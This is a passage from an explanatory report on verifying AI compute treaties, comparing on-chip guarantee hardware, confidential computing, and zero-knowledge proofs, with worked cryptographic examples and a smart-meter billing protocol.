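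Moving the verdict into the module adds much more to the trusted base than the line of code that makes the comparison. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) has separate chapters on the guarantee processor, the secure enclosure, the cryptography hardware and how encrypted clusters are formed. All of these must work as claimed, along with the software that interprets the traffic. If the parties want to change the rules later, they must also trust the mechanism that installs new ones, because anyone who controls it controls the verdict. The AI chip itself must do only the work its instructions describe, or the count will be wrong.

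Putting everything in one guarantee processor makes it easier to protect, but Ansari points out that it also creates a single point of failure. The published work had not yet established how much the AI chip would slow down if another processor handled all its traffic. Ansari says hardware that counts operations on the chip still needs research, and cites estimates that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to install in enough data centres.

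A FlexHEG has one advantage over TRIS. A data centre contains thousands of identical AI chips, so inspectors could take many units away and destroy them, provided those units have not yet processed anything secret. But a hidden switch in the design of the guarantee processor would be in every copy.

### Confidential computing

Many processors on sale already have features that could support a verdict inside the chip. Confidential computing keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory, so that even the operator of the machine cannot read them. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, examines whether the same features could serve an AI agreement. ("TEE" stands for trusted execution environment, the protected area in which the program runs.)

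When the machine starts, the chip would hash each piece of software before it runs. The chip would then sign the hashes with a key from its manufacturer and send them to whoever asks. The verifying party would compare them with the hashes of an agreed program, which might log each job, check that the job uses a permitted model and report only the outcome. If the hashes match, the verifying party would know which program started without seeing the data.

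Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the start-up Tinfoil already use this technique to show customers that nobody else can read what they send to an AI service. A considerable advantage over FlexHEG is that rival states would get a technology already in commercial use, which companies have a reason to improve whether or not there is a treaty.

However, the trusted base is very large. It includes the main processor, the AI chips, the built-in software of both, the operating system's core, the drivers, the program that reaches the verdict, and the manufacturers' keys. Anyone who holds one of these keys, or can get the manufacturer to certify a new one, could sign a false report without having the chip. States would be relying on AMD, Intel and Nvidia, all American companies, so China would have an obvious objection.

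The designers mainly wanted to keep out other software on the machine and dishonest administrators, but here the opponent may be a state that owns the building. Gloria Z considers it relatively easy for such an opponent to extract keys by tapping the connection between processor and memory. Software attacks have also worked. PlunderVolt, for example, changes the processor's voltage until the processor makes errors that reveal a key.

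The hashes can also omit settings that change how the program behaves. An audit of WhatsApp's system by the security firm Trail of Bits concentrated on such settings. An operator could change one without changing the hashes, so the signed report would still look correct.

Honest reports from one protected area don't cover the rest of the machine. In an example by Gloria Z, a data centre has 10,000 AI chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. The operator shows the verifying party perfect reports but diverts 1% of the capacity to a second, hidden program. At 10^17 operations a second, that program would reach 10^24 operations in about 116 days. 10^24 is the strict limit in the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Gloria Z held a fellowship. The verifying party therefore needs, besides a verdict on each program, some other measurement showing that the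 reported programs account for the whole machine.

Baker and colleagues take a similar view of the trade-off. Features inside the chip could eventually give the smallest margin of error, because they can measure the chip's work more closely than anything else can. But these features have severe security problems, and states might have to replace insecure chips already in use. External devices can be fitted to existing chips and designed for security from the start.

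### What the raw data give away

Whether the module needs to reach the verdict itself depends on how much an outside analyst could learn from the raw record. For a warhead, even 17 numbers reveal too much. For AI hardware, how much the record reveals depends heavily on what the module measures.

A network tap between AI chips copies the data they exchange. In the version Baker and colleagues consider, this data includes the programs the chips run and may include parts of the model and its training data. If a company's main asset is its model, sending out that record would hand over the asset. The case for keeping the analysis close to the tap is therefore as strong as it is for warheads.

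Power readings contain much less. The best available figure comes from earlier research that Ansari reports. Researchers trained classifiers to tell AI training from other work, using records of jobs from computing clusters, including a public data set from the MIT Supercloud. The inputs were the cluster's power use and network traffic, plus how busy each chip and its memory were. The classifiers were right 95% of the time across ten types of model. Nobody in these tests was trying to disguise a job, and Ansari knows of no published study that gives the false alarm rate for power readings alone.

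This result does not settle whether power readings are too sensitive to release. An agreement on training would require telling training from other work, so the classifiers extracted little that the monitored party would not have to declare anyway. They also had data on the chips' internal activity, as well as readings from an external meter. To show a harmful leak, a study would have to recover something outside the agreement, such as a model's design or when a new model was ready.

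Leaks of that kind are possible when measurements are fine enough. Processors keep internal counters of events such as instructions and memory accesses, which would be useful for checking how much work a chip has done. Gloria Z cites an attack called CounterSEVeillance, which used such counters to recover secrets from a protected program, because the program behaved slightly differently depending on the secret values. Encrypted traffic can also reveal information, because someone who knows when certain requests were sent can match them to bursts of data and work out which user sent which.

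The size of the record also limits how much can be stolen through it. A large model might take up a terabyte. At the rack meter's 0.7 MB a day, copying it out would take nearly 4,000 years, even if every byte carried stolen data. The monitored party can therefore accept a slow meter without fearing for its models, but the record could still leak smaller secrets, such as a 32-byte encryption key or a schedule of training runs. If the meter takes a million readings a second, copying out the model would take only about a day and a half.

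The argument from secrecy is convincing for network taps and for counters inside the chip, but much weaker for a meter that takes one reading a second. Even where the record is secret, that doesn't mean the module must reach the verdict. The record could stay on the premises while the monitored party proves a claim about it, or while both sides watch samples of it being examined.

### Stopping a violation as it happens

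Supporters of a verdict inside the module also make an argument that does not depend on secrecy. If the module detects that a limit has been passed, it can stop the chip, whereas a signed record read a week later comes too late to do so. Ansari lists a proposal for tamper-proof caps that halt a chip automatically after a set number of operations.

For many rules, a sensor doesn't have to be able to stop a violation. The test-ban network can't stop an explosion, but it makes one hard to hide. Suppose a state would gain *G* from a secret violation and lose *L* if exposed, and the chance of exposure is *p*. The state has no incentive to cheat as long as *p* × *L* is greater than *G*. If the loss would be ten times the gain, any chance of exposure above one in ten is enough to deter it. Now suppose an operator diverts 1% of a data centre for a 116-day run. If the verifying party reads the records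 weekly and they show the diversion, it finds out when the run is about 6% complete, and other states have more than three months to respond.

This reply works only for rules where violations are slow, others can still respond once they know, and the violator minds being found out.

Some limits can be broken before the parties have time to respond. If the operator in the same example used the whole data centre instead of 1%, the run would reach 10^24 operations in 28 hours. Weekly readings would show the violation only after it was over. The parties could read the records every hour, but they would still need to agree on a response and carry it out within the day.

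Other violations cannot be undone. A rule might forbid a company from releasing a dangerous model, or from letting anyone use it before it has passed certain tests. A model is a file, and once copies have spread, no penalty will bring them back. The same goes for a ban on using AI in cyberattacks, which may do all their damage within minutes. Deterrence can still work against a state that fears the consequences, but it has to work every time.

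Some violators are not afraid of exposure. A thief with stolen passwords does not care whether the company's government is punished. A state may not care either if it expects its new model to give it such a lead that nobody can punish it, since *L* is then close to zero.

An automatic stop would help against the thief, who can use the machine but probably can't take it apart. It would help much less against the state, which owns the building and can cut the module open. Ansari argues that against states, the realistic aim is hardware that shows tampering rather than prevents it, like the seals international nuclear inspectors use. But a seal won't deter a state that has stopped hiding what it is doing. An automatic stop is therefore most useful against fast or irreversible violations by people who can't get past the enclosure.

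Letting the module act on its verdict also introduces dangers. In the rack example, the two sides disagreed about a 40-second gap in the readings. If the module had contained the verifying party's version of the rule and had been able to cut the power, it would have shut down the rack just after 06:00 on Thursday, twelve hours before the load was due to fall. The lost work could not have been recovered, even if the parties had later settled the wording of the rule. A rival that had found a way to trigger false alarms could also shut down thousands of racks in a crisis.

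Baker and colleagues therefore advise caution about verification tools that can also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. If the monitored party is one of them, it can refuse and carry on. If it isn't, other states can shut down its data centres without its consent. Waiting for approval also uses up the time that an automatic stop was meant to save.

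One way to reduce these problems is to put only a counter in the hardware. In a design by Petrie that Ansari describes, small circuits on the AI chip hold a usage allowance that goes down with each computation. The chip stops when the allowance reaches zero, unless someone has supplied a new licence. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, or up to nine times as many as a 6502 processor. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100 chip.

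The decision whether to issue the next licence could then be made outside the module, using signed records and software that both sides can read. If each licence allowed the 10,000 chips a joint total of 10^23 operations, a violation at full speed could last less than three hours before the chips needed a new one. The counter, the licence check and the licensing key would be in the trusted base, but the rules about what counts as training, or as a dangerous model, would not. However, the licensing body could shut down an honest data centre by refusing to renew its licence, and the allowance limits only the amount of computation, so it cannot stop anyone from copying a finished model.

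## Why an untrusted computer can make a zero-knowledge proof

Under a third view, the monitored party keeps both the readings and the analysis. In the rack example, the sensor module would sign a commitment to each day's readings and give the readings only to the monitored party. That party's own computer would then apply the 72-hour rule and output "within the limit". The verifying party can accept this result if the computer also supplies a proof that the result follows from the signed readings, and if the verifying party can check the proof without seeing the readings. Without such a proof, nobody would normally accept a result about the monitored party from that party's own computer.

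Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, defined zero-knowledge proofs and explained their purpose. They imagine two parties who could deal safely if an angel, or anyone else the second party trusted, told the second party whether the first was telling the truth. A zero-knowledge proof should be able to replace the angel. The information barriers for warheads were attempts to build such a trusted go-between out of electronics. A proof removes the go-between from the analysis, but the measurement still needs one because no proof can show that a meter was accurate.

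### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

In its original form, a zero-knowledge proof is an exchange of messages about a statement between a prover and a verifier. Both use random numbers, and at the end the verifier accepts or rejects the statement.

*Completeness* means that if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the verifying party accepts with overwhelming probability. *Soundness* means that if the statement is false, the chance of acceptance is negligible, whatever the proof maker does. The original definition covers every possible machine in the proof maker's role, however fast. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the verifying party does not have to trust that machine or know its program, as long as it can trust its own random numbers. Repeating the exchange makes the chance of error as small as the parties like.

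*Zero knowledge* protects the monitored party. *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge* (Vadhan, 2007) informally describes it as the verifying party learning nothing except that the statement is true. The exact definition requires that the verifying party, knowing only that the statement is true, could have composed conversations that nobody can tell apart from real ones. A real conversation then cannot have taught it anything more.

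The protocol has to pass this test even if the verifying party breaks the rules. In an early example from the 1989 paper, the verifying party makes up numbers and the proof maker replies which of them are squares in a certain kind of arithmetic. A party that follows the rules already knows the answers because of how it built the numbers. But a party that breaks the rules can include 42 and learn whether it is a square, which it may have had no practical way to compute. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore designed a more careful protocol for the same statement.

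### A proof in small numbers

*Efficient Signature Generation by Smart Cards* (Schnorr, 1991) describes a protocol that lets a card prove to a terminal that it holds a secret number without revealing the number. The card's claim is much simpler than one about a rack's power use, but the proof works in a similar way.

The example uses arithmetic modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The powers of 2 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, after which they repeat. Because there are eleven of them, the exponents work modulo 11. The monitored party's secret is 7, and it publishes 2^7 = 13. Anyone can recover this secret by seeing that 13 is seventh in the list, but nobody knows a practical way to recover it when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

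One round goes like this, in the form set out in Security Protocols Open Repository's *Schnorr's Protocol*:

1. The proof maker picks a random number, 4, and keeps it secret. It sends 2^4 = 16.
2. The verifying party picks a challenge at random from 0 to 10, and sends 3.
3. The proof maker responds with 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, which is 3 modulo 11.
4. The verifying party checks that 2^response equals the first message × 13^challenge. The left side is 2^3 = 8. On the right, 13^3 leaves 12, and 16 × 12 = 192, which also leaves 8.

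The check works because 13 is 2^7, so the right side is 2^4 × 2^21. The exponents add up to 25, which is what the proof maker computed.

A proof maker that does not know the secret can still pass if it guesses the challenge before sending its first message. Suppose it guesses 3. It picks a response, say 5, and works backwards to the first message that fits, which is 18. These numbers fit because 2^5 = 32 and 18 × 12 = 216 both leave a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. The proof maker passes if the challenge is 3, but it has no answer ready for any other challenge.

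It cannot prepare for two challenges at once. In the honest example, the response to a challenge of 3 is 3, and the response to a challenge of 5 would be 4 + 5 × 7 = 39, or 6 modulo 11. If someone subtracts one response from the other, the random number 4 drops out:

```
6 − 3 = (5 − 3) × secret   (modulo 11)
    3 = 2 × secret
```

The secret must be 7, because 2 × 7 = 14, which leaves 3 when divided by 11. Anyone who can answer two challenges after the same first message can compute the secret this way. A proof maker that cannot compute it can therefore answer at most one of the eleven challenges. It passes one round with probability at most 1/11, and five rounds, each with a new first message and challenge, with probability at most 1/161,051. Schnorr suggested drawing the challenge from 2^72 possibilities, so that a guess succeeds about once in 5 × 10^21 attempts and one round is enough.

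### What the verifying party learns

The cheat's trick of working backwards also shows why an honest run reveals so little. The verifying party can work backwards too, choosing the challenge 3 and the response 5 and then computing the first message 18. The resulting conversation passes the check. The real conversation was 16, 3, 3. An honest run is equally likely to produce either one, so the verifying party could have composed conversations like the real one without any help. The real one convinced it because the proof maker had to send 16 before knowing the challenge.

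A state can't convince the United Nations, or anyone else who was not there, with a written record of the conversation, because the verifying party could have made it up. Schnorr's signature scheme solves this by replacing the challenge with a hash. The proof maker hashes its first message together with the text it is signing, and uses the result as the challenge. It can't choose the challenge first, because any change to the first message changes the hash. The proof is then a file that anyone can check at any time.

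But a cheat can now prepare an answer to one challenge and privately try different first messages until the hash happens to match that challenge. With eleven possible challenges, this takes about eleven tries. A proof that relies on a hash must therefore give a cheat such a small chance on each try that even billions of billions of tries would not help.

Schnorr also warned that his protocol is not strictly zero-knowledge when there are so many possible challenges. A dishonest verifying party might compute its challenge from the first message instead of picking it at random. If there were only eleven possible challenges, it could still have composed the conversation alone by working backwards repeatedly until the challenge matched the first message, but 2^72 possible challenges make this infeasible. Schnorr thought it unlikely that the response would reveal anything useful, but a state with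 valuable secrets may want a stronger assurance, which it can get by requiring the verifying party to commit to its challenge before the first message arrives.

### From a secret number to a whole program

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that, if secure encryption exists, there is a zero-knowledge proof for every true statement that a computer could check quickly given the right evidence. The claim about the rack, which concerns a program run on hundreds of thousands of readings, is such a statement because the readings are the evidence and a short program can check them.

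To prove that such a program ran correctly, the proof maker first turns it into equations. For each second, the rack program has a reading, a mark that is 1 if the reading is above 100 kW and 0 otherwise, and a running count. The "if" and "otherwise" lines in the meter's program become two equations:

```
mark × (mark − 1) = 0
run = mark × (previous run + 1)
```

The first equation allows only 0 or 1. The second adds one to the count when the mark is 1 and resets it when the mark is 0.

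The equations must also tie the mark to the reading, and comparisons are awkward to write as equations. One way is to measure in whole watts and write the gap between the reading and the limit in binary, with an equation for each digit checking that it is 0 or 1. If the mark is wrong, the gap comes out negative, and a negative number cannot be written this way. Seventeen digits are enough for readings up to about 230 kW. The same method can check that the count never goes above 259,200. Each second of readings produces about 40 equations in total, so a million equations cover about seven hours.

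Walfish and Blumberg, in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, explain how a single random check can test them all. In a simplified version, the error in an equation is its left side minus its right side, so every error is zero if the program ran correctly. Adding up the errors would not be a safe test, because a cheat could balance an error of +2 with one of −2. Instead, the errors are the coefficients of a polynomial:

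```
Q(t) = error1 × t + error2 × t² + error3 × t³ + ...
```

Q(t) is zero for every value of t if all the equations hold, but for only a few values if even one is false. The errors +2 and −2 in the first two equations give 2t − 2t², which is zero only when t is 0 or 1.

The verifying party picks t at random from a field, here a number system with 2^128 elements. If at least one of the million equations is false, Q is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most one million. A nonzero polynomial has at most as many zeros as its degree, so Q is zero for at most a million values of t. The chance that a random t hides the error is therefore at most a million divided by 2^128, which is about 2^-108, or one in 3.4 × 10^32.

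This chance is so small that trying repeatedly in private is hopeless. The data centre of 10,000 AI chips in the earlier example performs 10^19 operations a second. Even if each operation were a complete attempt to find a lucky hash, the data centre would take about a million years on average to find one.

With the polynomial, one false equation shows up at almost every value of t. If the verifying party instead checked 1,000 of the million equations at random, it would miss a single false one 99.9% of the time.

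However, the verifying party can't work out Q(t) itself, because it does not have the readings. If it asked for the answer, a cheat would always reply "zero". So the proof maker has to commit to all the numbers in its equations, in an encoded form, before it learns t. If it knew t in advance, it could choose errors that cancelled out at that value, just as a cheat in Schnorr's protocol can prepare for a challenge it has guessed. Once it has t, it answers a few questions about the encoded numbers, and its answers must fit the commitment, the equations and one another. In some methods the verifying party asks its questions one at a time, which Walfish and Blumberg compare to a lawyer cornering a lying witness.

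To keep the readings secret, the proof maker mixes fresh random numbers into the encoding, so that the few values it reveals look random. In Schnorr's protocol, the random number 4 hid the product 3 × 7 in the same way.

Researchers wanted such proofs even where nothing was secret. *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991) deals with computations too large to check by hand and too important to trust to one machine. With its method, "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers", and only the small checker has to be reliable. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum later designed proofs that let a client check a server's result in little more time than it takes to read the input. Only the checker saves work, since making a proof takes far more computing than running the program.

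### Tying the proof to the meter

For the rack, the monitored party has to prove that it knows readings that satisfy the rule and open the commitment signed by the sensor.

The module needs only a small change to its midnight routine. It sends the file to the monitored party alone, and gives the verifying party a signed commitment:

```
at midnight:
    r = new random number
    c = hash(r, meter number, date, today's file)
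    send c and sign(c) to both parties
    send today's file and r to the monitored party only
```

The verifying party checks the signature on *c* in the ordinary way. The proof then covers a program with two parts:

```
both parties know:          meter number, four dates, four values of c
only the proof maker knows: four daily files, four values of r

check 1: each file, hashed with its r, meter number and date, gives its c
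check 2: the run above 100 kW never exceeds 259,200 seconds
```

It takes four files because a run of just over 72 hours can touch four calendar days. The hash function also has to be turned into equations, which adds a great many to the total.

The first check ties the proof to the readings the sensor signed. Without it, the proof would show only that the proof maker knows some readings that satisfy the rule, which is always true. The proof maker could invent four days of zeros and produce a valid proof about them while the rack ran at 140 kW. Soundness would not prevent this, because it only protects against false statements, and this statement would be true. With the check, the invented file fails because its hash does not match the signed commitment.

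The meter number and date matter for the same reason. Without them, the monitored party could prove that the rule holds for an idle rack next door, or keep reusing last month's quietest days. It might also leave out a bad day. Rial and Danezis prevent this in *Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering*, a billing protocol for household electricity. Their meter numbers its readings and signs each number with the commitment to the reading, so any gap is visible. This works only if the other party knows how many readings to expect. Otherwise, they suggest that the meter also sign the total number of readings at the end of the period. The rack meter would need a signed total too, because it can lose 40 readings in a restart.

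That 40-second gap led to a dispute over one line of the program, and the two sides resolved it by comparing their runs step by step. They could not do this if the verifying party had only a proof. The verifying party would know which program the monitored party had used, since the proof is about a particular program, but it would see none of the intermediate results. It could ask for further proofs, for example that the four files contain 345,560 readings, or that 302,360 of them are above 100 kW, but each would reveal another number, and the monitored party might refuse.

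The parties would still be better off than with a sealed module that released only a verdict, because once they agreed on the missing line, the monitored party could use the old files and commitments to prove compliance with the new version of the rule, without anyone opening the meter.

### What a faulty proof maker can do

For soundness, the verifying party relies on its own computer to check the proof, and on random challenges from that computer or from a hash. The monitored party relies on its own computer to keep the readings secret.

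| Fault | Harm to the verifying party | Harm to the monitored party |
|---|---|---|
| The proof maker miscalculates | None, because the check fails | It has to make the proof again |
| A hidden switch makes the proof maker claim a false verdict | None, because the check fails | It may come under suspicion |
| The proof maker refuses to work | It gets no verdict | It has to explain the silence |
| The proof maker uses predictable random numbers | None | Its readings may leak |
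| The proof maker sends out more than the proof | None | Its readings may leak |
| The verifying party uses predictable challenges | It may accept a false verdict | None |

In Schnorr's protocol, bad random numbers can easily give away the secret. If the verifying party knows that the proof maker picked 4 as its random number, it can solve 4 + 3 × secret = 3 modulo 11 and get 7. If the proof maker uses the same number twice, the verifying party can find the secret without knowing that number, by applying the same subtraction that exposed the cheat to the two responses to different challenges. In both cases the proofs are still sound, and the verifying party would notice nothing wrong with them.

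The monitored party can protect itself by choosing the computer that makes the proof. It can build the computer from its own chips, write its own software and keep the machine in a locked room with a single outgoing cable. The verifying party has no reason to inspect any of this. The analysis therefore avoids the problem that MacArthur and colleagues describe, in which each party wants to be the last to handle a shared device. Rial and Danezis likewise let customers run the calculation on any device or service they trust, because the choice does not affect whether the result is correct.

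The sensor module, however, is a shared device that also picks random numbers. Rial and Danezis warn that whoever supplies the meter could rig the starting value of its random number generator and would then know *r*, the secret number, in every commitment. In their protocol the meter commits to each reading separately, so the supplier could work out a reading by trying all the plausible values until one matched its commitment. A single commitment to a whole day's file is harder to attack, but someone who knew *r* could still test a precise guess at the file's contents.

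Their remedy is to have the meter sign the readings directly and give the signature only to the customer. The customer then makes new commitments, using random numbers of their own, and proves in zero knowledge that they hold a valid signature on the committed readings. For a treaty, this would also prevent the module from passing stolen data to the verifying party hidden in the signature's random-looking digits, because that party would never see the signature.

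The proof system has no remedy for a proof maker that refuses to work. The definition by Goldwasser and colleagues guarantees that a proof maker can convince the verifying party of a true statement, but it provides no way to show that a statement is false. If the rack broke the rule, the monitored party cannot prove that the rack complied, so the verifying party receives no proof. The same happens if the computer breaks down. The agreement therefore has to set a deadline after which a missing proof counts as a violation or leads to an inspection, and an honest party would be wise to keep a spare proof maker.

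### Attested hardware has to compute honestly

Confidential computing also keeps the data hidden, but the verifying party has to rely on the chip's signed report of which program it started. Walfish and Blumberg point out that this requires a chain of trust and the assumption that the hardware works correctly. If a hidden circuit in the chip alters the result, the verifying party receives a false verdict with a valid signature.

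With a proof, the verifying party checks the result itself, so it does not matter who made the proof maker's chips or whether they contain a hidden switch. There is no manufacturer's key to steal. The sensor module's key still matters, because anyone who copied it could sign invented readings and make a valid proof about them. Many practical proofs also use hashes or similar tools for their commitments, and those proofs are sound only against machines that cannot break these tools. A faster or maliciously designed processor does not help a cheat unless it can break them.

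*Verifiable ASICs*, by Wahby, Howald and colleagues, uses this property to guard against hidden circuits. A government might need a fast chip that only a foreign factory can make. In the paper's design, the foreign chip does the work and proves each result, and a slower, trusted chip checks the proofs. The trusted chip could come from an older factory at home, or be a processor as old as the 6502. The protocol is sound whatever the foreign chip's resources or strategy.

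The foreign chip could still attack the checker in other ways, so Wahby and colleagues assume that the two can communicate only through an agreed connection. They suggest that this may require separate power supplies and shielding. This separation would be easier under a treaty, because the checker could be in another country and receive only a file. Their protocol does not provide zero knowledge, which they did not need because one owner has both chips, but the monitored party would need it.

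This division of labour suits rival states. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, advises each side to treat any chip it did not make at home as untrusted, even after inspecting it. Attested hardware requires both sides to rely on the same chip, so at least one would have to trust a chip it did not make. But the monitored party can make a zero-knowledge proof on its own chips, and the verifying party can check the proof on its own. Cankaya still treats these proofs only as a tentative plan B for AI data centres, to be used if they mature. In his plan A, the monitored party enters randomly chosen parts of the record into an isolated computer that both sides guard.

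## Electricity meters that sign and customers who prove the bill

The most fully developed design of this kind is for household electricity. Rial and Danezis published it in 2011, with security proofs and working software. The customer is the monitored party, the electricity supplier is the verifying party, and the meter is the sensor module.

### What half-hourly readings give away

Suppliers want to charge more when demand is high, so that customers move some of their use to quieter hours. The bill then depends on when customers use electricity as well as how much, so smart meters take a reading every half hour or so. Most projects at the time sent all of these readings to the supplier. According to Rial and Danezis, the readings can reveal when a home is empty, when people eat and work, and even whether they are fasting. In a 2014 talk, *Engineering privacy-friendly computations*, Danezis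 recalls that German police in the 1970s found a hideout of the Red Army Faction, a militant group, from records of low electricity use and cash payment. Researchers with much finer measurements could tell which of 1,200 films some televisions were showing, with up to 92% accuracy.

Privacy concerns halted the compulsory introduction of smart meters in the Netherlands. Rial and Danezis argue that, contrary to the usual assumption, households need not give up privacy to get time-of-use bills, because the supplier needs only the total and proof that it is correct.

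### Why the meter does not work out the bill

The meter could calculate the bill itself and send only that, as an earlier design for pay-as-you-drive car insurance does. Danezis grants that this is attractive because the readings never leave the meter and the meter has to resist tampering anyway.

Rial and Danezis object that such a meter is larger, more expensive and harder for the authorities to certify. A new tariff structure would require a remote upgrade or a visit to every home, and a second company could not bill from the same readings. The customer's privacy would also depend on a sealed box from the supplier, which has no incentive to spend money on protecting that privacy. Tariffs can also change often. In Spain they changed every hour, according to *Privacy-preserving smart metering revisited* (Rial, Danezis and Kohlweiss, 2016).

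*Plug-in privacy for Smart Metering billing*, by Jawurek, Johns and Kerschbaum, describes a similar protocol developed at about the same time and adds an objection that matters more for a treaty. A trusted module that calculates prices has to receive and check the tariff, so it needs an incoming channel, which someone has to build and verify. The rack meter would have the same problem if the parties expected to change its limit. Three lines of code were enough for a fixed limit of 100 kW, but to change the limit the module would have to accept messages from outside, and a message might set off a hidden switch.

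The meter in Rial and Danezis's design therefore measures, commits and signs. It needs no updates, and everything else happens on a device that the customer chooses.

### From the readings to the bill

In its general form the protocol works like this:

1. The supplier signs each line of the tariff and sends the lines to the customer.
2. Every half hour, the meter adds one to a counter and makes a commitment to the reading and another to the time. It signs both together with the counter, and gives the customer the reading, the signature and the random numbers it used.
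3. At the end of the billing period, the customer's device works out the price of each reading and makes a commitment to it. It also makes a zero-knowledge proof that the price follows from the committed reading and a tariff line the supplier signed.
4. The device sends the supplier the total, the commitments, the meter's signatures and the proofs.
5. The supplier checks the signatures and proofs, then combines the price commitments to check the total.

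The supplier can detect when a customer leaves out an expensive reading. Suppose the last bill ended with reading 4,000. Three weeks of half-hourly readings make 1,008, so the supplier expects signatures on the numbers 4,001 to 5,008. If the customer drops reading 4,500 and moves the later ones up, the supplier tests the signature on reading 4,501 against the number 4,500. The check fails because the meter signed that reading as number 4,501, and signing it under a new number would require the meter's key. The supplier would also notice if the customer left out the last few readings, because it knows how many half hours have passed.

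A customer might also apply last year's cheaper tariff, which still carries a valid signature. The suggested remedy is for the supplier to sign each new tariff with a new key.

The general form can handle tariffs that depend on the hidden reading. Suppose the first 3 units cost 2 each, the next 4 cost 5 each, and any beyond that cost 8. The supplier signs three lines:

| From | To | Cost of all units below this line | Price per unit |
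|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | Maximum | 26 | 8 |

A reading of 9 falls on the last line and costs 26 + (9 − 7) × 8 = 42. The customer's device proves that it holds the supplier's signature on some line, that the reading lies within that line's range and that the price follows from the formula. The supplier does not learn which line applies.

To show that the reading is at least 7, the device proves that the reading minus 7, here 2, is not negative. The rack example did this with binary digits, but Rial and Danezis use squares. If *m* is a non-negative whole number, 4*m* + 1 is always the sum of three squares. Here *m* is 2, and 9 = 2² + 2² + 1². If *m* were a negative whole number, 4*m* + 1 would also be negative, and squares cannot add up to a negative number.

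### A bill the supplier can check by multiplying

Ordinary time-of-use billing doesn't need these proofs. The supplier already knows the price for each half hour, so only the readings are secret, and the bill is a weighted sum. Rial and Danezis describe a fast version for this case.

The scheme relies on commitments that the supplier can do arithmetic on. The meter computes each commitment as g^reading × h^random number, where *g* and *h* are public numbers, and keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime or similar number. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their readings. Raising a commitment to a power gives a commitment to the reading multiplied by that power.

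The following example takes *g* = 3 and *h* = 4 and keeps remainders after division by 83. The readings are 3, 5 and 2, and the prices are 2, 4 and 1.

| Reading | Random number | Commitment | Price | Reading × price | Random number × price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3^3 × 4^4 = 23 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 3^5 × 4^1 = 59 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 3^2 × 4^6 = 12 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| | | | **Total** | **28** | **18** |

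The customer sends the bill, 28, and the combined random number, 18. The supplier has the three signed commitments and the prices, and computes two numbers:

```
from the commitments:  23^2 × 59^4 × 12^1  leaves 4
from the bill:         3^28 × 4^18         leaves 4
```

They match, so the supplier accepts the bill. If the customer had claimed 27, the second line would have left 29.

The supplier learns the bill and almost nothing else. Readings of 2, 5 and 4 would also have cost 28, and with some other set of random numbers they would have produced the same three commitments and the same 18.

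The check is safe only if the customer can't write *h* as a power of *g*. In this small example anyone can find that 3^8 leaves 4, so adding 1 to the combined random number has the same effect as adding 8 to the bill. The customer could then send 20 and 19 instead of 28 and 18, and the supplier's check would still come out as 4. With full-size numbers the customer can't find this relation, just as nobody can work out the secret in Schnorr's protocol. However, the supplier sets up the numbers and may know the relation. A dishonest supplier could then claim a bill of 36 in court, using the pair 36 and 17, which also fits. The customer therefore signs the payment message, and the supplier cannot forge that signature on a higher bill.

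No protocol can hide what the bill reveals. Danezis describes a tariff that charges 1 for a single half hour and 0 for all the others, so the bill equals that half hour's reading. He suggests that customers add a random overpayment to each bill and claim some of it back at the end of the year. A state could not add noise to an answer such as "within the limit" in the same way. It would have to examine each rule before agreeing and count how many similar questions the verifying party had already asked.

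### If the supplier rigged the meter

The supplier often provides the meter, and the basic protocol does not protect a customer whose supplier has rigged the meter's random numbers. In the example, such a supplier sees the commitment 23 and knows that the random number was 4. It computes 4^4, which leaves a remainder of 7, and then multiplies by 3 until it reaches 23. This takes three multiplications (21, 63, 23), so the reading was 3.

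In the repaired version, the meter signs plain readings for the customer alone, and the customer's device makes the commitments using its own random numbers. The meter does less work, but the customer must now prove possession of a signature for every reading, so the fast version loses its main advantage. A household may decide that its supplier is unlikely to rig the meter, but states that expect such attacks would need the proofs.

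In 2016 Rial and colleagues found that a rigged meter might still pass information to the supplier in the customer's messages, through either its public keys or the number of readings. The meter can fix its keys before it takes any readings. The number of readings could carry a code, so they suggest keeping it constant. The rack meter would break that rule when it restarted and lost 40 readings, unless it later filled the gap with signed entries marked "missing".

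Rial and Danezis left out another kind of collusion, between the customer and the meter, by assuming that the meter resists tampering. The assumption is reasonable for electricity, because each meter has its own key and a stolen one affects only one household's bills. In a treaty, the monitored party may be a state with its own laboratories, and it could use one stolen key to conceal a banned training run. A treaty could use the billing protocol's method to keep the analysis outside the sensor, but the sensor would need protection against a much stronger opponent than the electricity meter was designed to resist.

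### Measured costs

Rial and Danezis timed their software on one core of a 2.83 GHz server processor. The test bill covered 1,000 readings, or about three weeks. With the larger of their two key sizes, the rates they report work out as follows:

| For 1,000 readings | General version | Fast version |
|---|---|---|
| Customer makes the proof | 41 seconds | 4 milliseconds |
| Supplier checks it | 89 seconds | 35 milliseconds |
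| Data sent | 10.6 MB | 250 KB |

They estimated that one processor core could check three weeks of bills from the fast version for all 27 million British households in about 12 days. They also built a web browser version, which took 190 milliseconds to prove a week's bill.

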